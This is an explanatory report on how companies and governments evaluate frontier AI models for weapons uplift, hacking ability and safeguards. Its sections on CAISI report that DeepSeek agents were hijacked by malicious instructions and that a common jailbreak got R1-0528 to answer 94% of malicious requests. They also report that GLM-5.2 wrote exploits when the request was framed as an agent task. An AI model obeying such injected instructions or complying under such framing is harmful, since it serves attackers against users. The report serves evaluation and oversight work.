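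More than a dozen experts also red-teamed Mythos Preview and gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift. They found that it saved time but didn't reliably produce new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

### Claude Opus 5.5, CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, in somewhat different ways. For CB-1, it compared Opus 5.5 with earlier models that it had already decided, as a precaution, to treat as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable as those models, so Anthropic extends the precaution, which dates from May 2025, to it and keeps the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that check conversations as they happen. Anthropic has still not established that any of these models meets the threshold.

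Anthropic's decision on CB-2 depended on red-teaming. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, and experts found that it had the same weaknesses. It struggled to come up with original ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that people outside the field didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that a model with these weaknesses can't replace scarce specialists and so doesn't meet the reworded threshold.

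The automated tests couldn't have settled the CB-2 decision. Mythos 5.1 did slightly better than Opus 5 on tests of designing new proteins (46.0% against 42.4%) and of choosing which protein designs to try in the laboratory (49.3% against 48.0%), but Anthropic's summary gives no score at which a model could stand in for a leading specialist. The company does give such a figure in its assessment of automated AI research. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a set of real engineering problems, and Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would reach 85%. Outsiders can see how far the model is from that figure, even if they dispute it, but for CB-2 they have to rely on the experts' judgment.

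In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out this dependence on tests that need many hours of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knows of is a task on designing RNA sequences, from Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8. Expert studies are slow and hard to repeat exactly, which matters when a company releases several models in a few months.

Anthropic avoids some of that work by comparing models with more capable ones. It gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, only automated biology tests because it was less capable than the company's best models. Haiku scored below Opus 5 on four tests related to CB-1, but Anthropic still treats Haiku as having reached that threshold. For CB-2, the company argued that Haiku had not crossed the threshold because stronger models hadn't. It applied the same reasoning to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which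 did worse than Opus 5.5 on most tests.

This is a sensible use of benchmarks, because a score can show that one model is weaker than another without measuring danger directly, and a model that is weaker in every relevant way can't be more dangerous. But that condition is hard to meet. Haiku did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it had trouble using the predictions to design new ones. Any mistake in an earlier judgment also carries over to the later ones. The conclusions about Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rest partly on the one about Opus 5.5, which rests partly on the experts' view of Mythos 5.1. If those experts overlooked a way in which Mythos 5.1 could replace a specialist, Anthropic would have to reconsider all four models.

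## How governments test models

A company chooses, runs and reports the tests in its own risk assessment. Government testers can check the company's claims, and they can also test models whose developers publish little about safety. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this work. Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026.

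### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and CAISI identified eleven of those in later reports.

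| Field | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybench, CVE-Bench |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified, Breakpoint |
| Science and knowledge | GPQA Diamond, HLE, MMLU-Pro, MMMLU |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024, SMT 2025 |

HLE and the two descendants of MMLU helped CAISI to compare general ability. None of its findings about risk depended on them.

The best US model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks, so the gap on the knowledge tests must have been smaller. One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

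The DeepSeek and US models differed much more on security. CAISI tested whether agents would follow malicious instructions designed to draw them away from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, did so 12 times as often as agents built on the leading US models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get past refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

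The design is open to objection because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without a company's filters, whereas GPT-5 and Opus 4 run on services that their developers control. For the security tests, gpt-oss is the fairest comparison because its weights are also public, but the headline figures combine several US models. CAISI partly answers this in later reports, explaining that it tests open-weight models without extra filters because a business that runs the model on its own computers would get it in that form. That is a good reason to publish the 94% figure as a warning to such businesses, but the figure doesn't show that DeepSeek trains its models less carefully than an American developer of open models would.

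The test of political narratives covers only one government's claims. It can show that DeepSeek's models repeat those claims more often than other models do, but not which models are most accurate about politics in general.

The evaluation's purpose is another reason to be suspicious of it. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". His description fits the software and cybersecurity results better than the others. But a political motive for choosing which models to test doesn't make the scores wrong, and CAISI has since published results that were less favorable to American companies.

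### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (1 May 2026) reports that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable US model, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that publicly known attacks never hijacked agents built on GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

CAISI also changed its methods. It now chooses its set of benchmarks before it sees the results, so it can't drop tests that a Chinese model does well on. To check it has set up a model properly, it first reproduces some of the scores the developer reported. It tests the capabilities of US models with the companies' external filters switched off.

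The two reports give these scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 42% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | 39% |
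| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly private) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% | – |

The Chinese models match or beat Opus 4.6 on the questions with short answers but are far behind it on the last three tests. In its own report, DeepSeek placed V4 about two months behind the best US models, while CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

DeepSeek's V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but by 16 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. The gap is probably wider on PortBench because that test separates strong models from weaker ones better. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, shows almost the same pattern, so the difference is weak evidence that DeepSeek tuned V4 to the public test. The hacking test also separates strong models from weaker ones well, even though it is public.

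The mathematics tests have become much less useful. SMT 2025 has only 58 problems, so a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 5 points. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt recommended by the model's developer, Z.ai. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure, in the same layout as HLE's prompt. Without it, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower, which is more than the difference between most of the models.

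### How CAISI calculates a lag in months

CAISI combines its test results using a simpler version of the item response theory that Sharma and colleagues applied to HLE. This version has no discrimination term, so it assumes that every task separates strong and weak models equally sharply. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. NIST scores V4 at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. The gap in total scores is usually smaller, because most tests include tasks that are easy for both models or hard for both.

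CAISI estimates the lag in months between the best US and Chinese models by plotting their abilities against their release dates and comparing the trends. V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

CAISI still uses HLE, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU in this calculation. It now calls them "historical" benchmarks and lists no scores on them for GLM-5.2, but older models' results on them help to set the scale. If an old model was tested on HLE and GPQA, and a new one on GPQA and PortBench, their GPQA results allow CAISI to place both models and all three tests on one scale. A saturated test can therefore remain useful, provided its errors don't distort the older results.

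The lag depends heavily on which tests CAISI includes. For V4, CAISI gave five fields equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only current test of abstract reasoning. In July CAISI no longer listed ARC-AGI-2 and had added a hacking test, ExploitBench. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which is about six months older. But GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within the margin of error of each other on all seven software, science and mathematics tests used for both. GLM-5.2's advantage comes mainly from cybersecurity, so the shorter lag doesn't show that Chinese models caught up by two months in every field.

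The UK's AI Security Institute reached a somewhat different estimate, finding that V4 and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Neither institute's figure is precise enough to establish whether the lag is, say, six months or eight.

### What CAISI measures about dangerous knowledge

None of the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment measures knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons. CAISI has a private set of sensitive biology questions, but it records only whether the model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is correct. A model that gave detailed but wrong answers would therefore get the same result as one that gave equally detailed, correct answers. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the US models, which supports the finding that its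 safeguards are weaker but is little evidence of how useful it would be to an attacker.

In the cybersecurity tests, refusals depended heavily on the form of the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, when the same work appeared as a task for an agent.

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions concern chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and that Scale keeps them private. The best of about 30 models scored roughly 67%, whereas Grok 4.20 scored 90% on WMDP's chemistry part, so DualChem leaves much more room for improvement. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a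 harmful use. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, which a question set alone can't measure.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI's newest published evaluation covers only cybersecurity. On 23 July 2026, CAISI and the UK institute released their results for Kimi K3, a few days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

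In ExploitBench, a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can from each of 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, compared with the 21.4% CAISI had given GLM-5.2 on the same test two weeks earlier. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary programs on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

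The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected networks.

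This evaluation is very different from the one in 2025 because it has no knowledge questions and requires a model to carry out long tasks with tools. It comes much closer to measuring a harmful ability directly, but it covers one danger with very few tasks.

### Results that CAISI no longer publishes

CAISI has since become much less open. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear politics or the industry's interests could influence the centre's findings, while others expect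 it to gain prominence and perhaps money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) objected in an August letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on political narratives, which the 2025 evaluation had treated as a main finding.

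The government also has a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed it in August but had not released it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. So outsiders can't tell whether the framework names any benchmark or score.

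### NIST's draft guidance for evaluators

NIST has tried to set common standards for tests such as MMLU. In January 2026 it published draft voluntary guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), mainly for technical staff who test models.

The draft has three parts. The first covers defining an evaluation's purpose and choosing benchmarks that suit it. For example, a buyer who wants a model to answer customers in Swahili would need different tests from an official who wants to know whether a model can attack a network. The second covers setting up and running the tests, and the third covers analysing and reporting the results.

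CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, first states its aims, then explains where CAISI ran the model, which filters were on, how much text the model could produce and which prompt it used for mathematics. It also gives standard errors with the scores. Readers can use these details to see why another tester might get a different result, which they can't do with the WMDP scores that Amazon and xAI published.

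The comment period ended on 31 March, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which researchers at Princeton University submitted during that period, presents findings on the reliability of AI agents. NIST had asked when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation.

In November NIST published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people do a task. NIST invites comments on it until 22 February 2027. It has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that process images as well as text.

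International guidance is narrower. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from NAAIMES, a network of ten members including the US, the UK and the EU. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build a test, test safeguards or interpret results, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

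### The UK institute's open software and private questions

The UK institute developed Inspect, free software for running evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset of questions with an answer key, a solver that sends each prompt to the model and collects the reply, and a scorer that marks the reply. The solver can also let the model take several steps with tools before it replies. Inspect keeps a log of prompts and replies, so a tester can check whether a low score came from wrong answers, refusals or badly formatted answers.

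The institute and its partners maintain a public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, including versions of MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HLE and WMDP. Shared code makes testers less likely to get very different scores for the same model, as they did for LLaMA on MMLU. Testers can still choose different prompts and reasoning budgets.

CAISI also uses Inspect. To evaluate GLM-5.2, it used Inspect's version of a science test, rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, and ran its agents with Inspect's standard agent program. Sharing the software makes the two governments' results easier to compare, but a fault in it could affect both.

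UK AISI keeps its most sensitive questions private. In May 2024 it reported that several leading models had answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It has since moved towards testing practical tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts on writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. The report also covers hacking at four levels of difficulty, as well as the skills a model would need to copy itself or speed up AI research.

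Outsiders can't read the institute's questions, but an expert baseline helps them interpret the results to some extent. This baseline has the same limits as the one for the Virology Capabilities Test, and outsiders also have to trust the institute's answer key. The institute publishes overall trends, research papers, tools and some assessments of named models. Outsiders can use these to follow progress but not to check individual answers.

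### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three systems that makes developers evaluate their models. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has the relevant high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

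The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they meet their obligations. The code's safety chapter covers risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must test for these risks rigorously and try to bring out a model's full abilities, so that a weak prompt doesn't make it look safe. They must also use independent evaluators unless the model qualifies for an exception. The testing methods listed in the code include question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies.

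Neither the Act nor the code names MMLU, HLE or WMDP, or sets a score that triggers a duty. The Commission can still consider benchmark results when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk, even if its training used less computation than the Act's threshold. It can also add benchmarks to the Act's rules later. Under the code, each signatory defines its own measurable risk tiers, so a WMDP score would carry some weight with the Commission if a company tied a tier to it. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI describe their thresholds by what people could do with a model, which leaves more room for judgment than a score would.

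The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must then give it access to the model through an interface or other means, including the source code. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

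### Access, private questions and power to act

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to closed models | Developers agree to it | Developers agree to it | The Commission can demand it |
| Private questions | Software, hacking, biology and chemistry | Chemistry and biology, among others | The law prescribes none |
| Power to act on a result | The centre has none of its own | The institute has none of its own | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal |

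Voluntary access has worked better than one might expect. US companies let CAISI test their models with external filters switched off, which is essential for measuring what the models can do. But a company that dislikes the results can stop cooperating, so the testers have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The Commission doesn't have this problem because it can demand access, but it has to justify the demand and needs people who can run difficult tests. If it relies on the companies' own evaluations, its conclusions will have the same weaknesses, such as small uplift trials and expert reviews that nobody can repeat.

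Any government can download and test an open-weight model without permission, but acting on the results is much harder. CAISI and the UK institute published their findings on Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released, but neither could have delayed the release. The Commission could order a company to stop offering an open-weight model in the EU, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.
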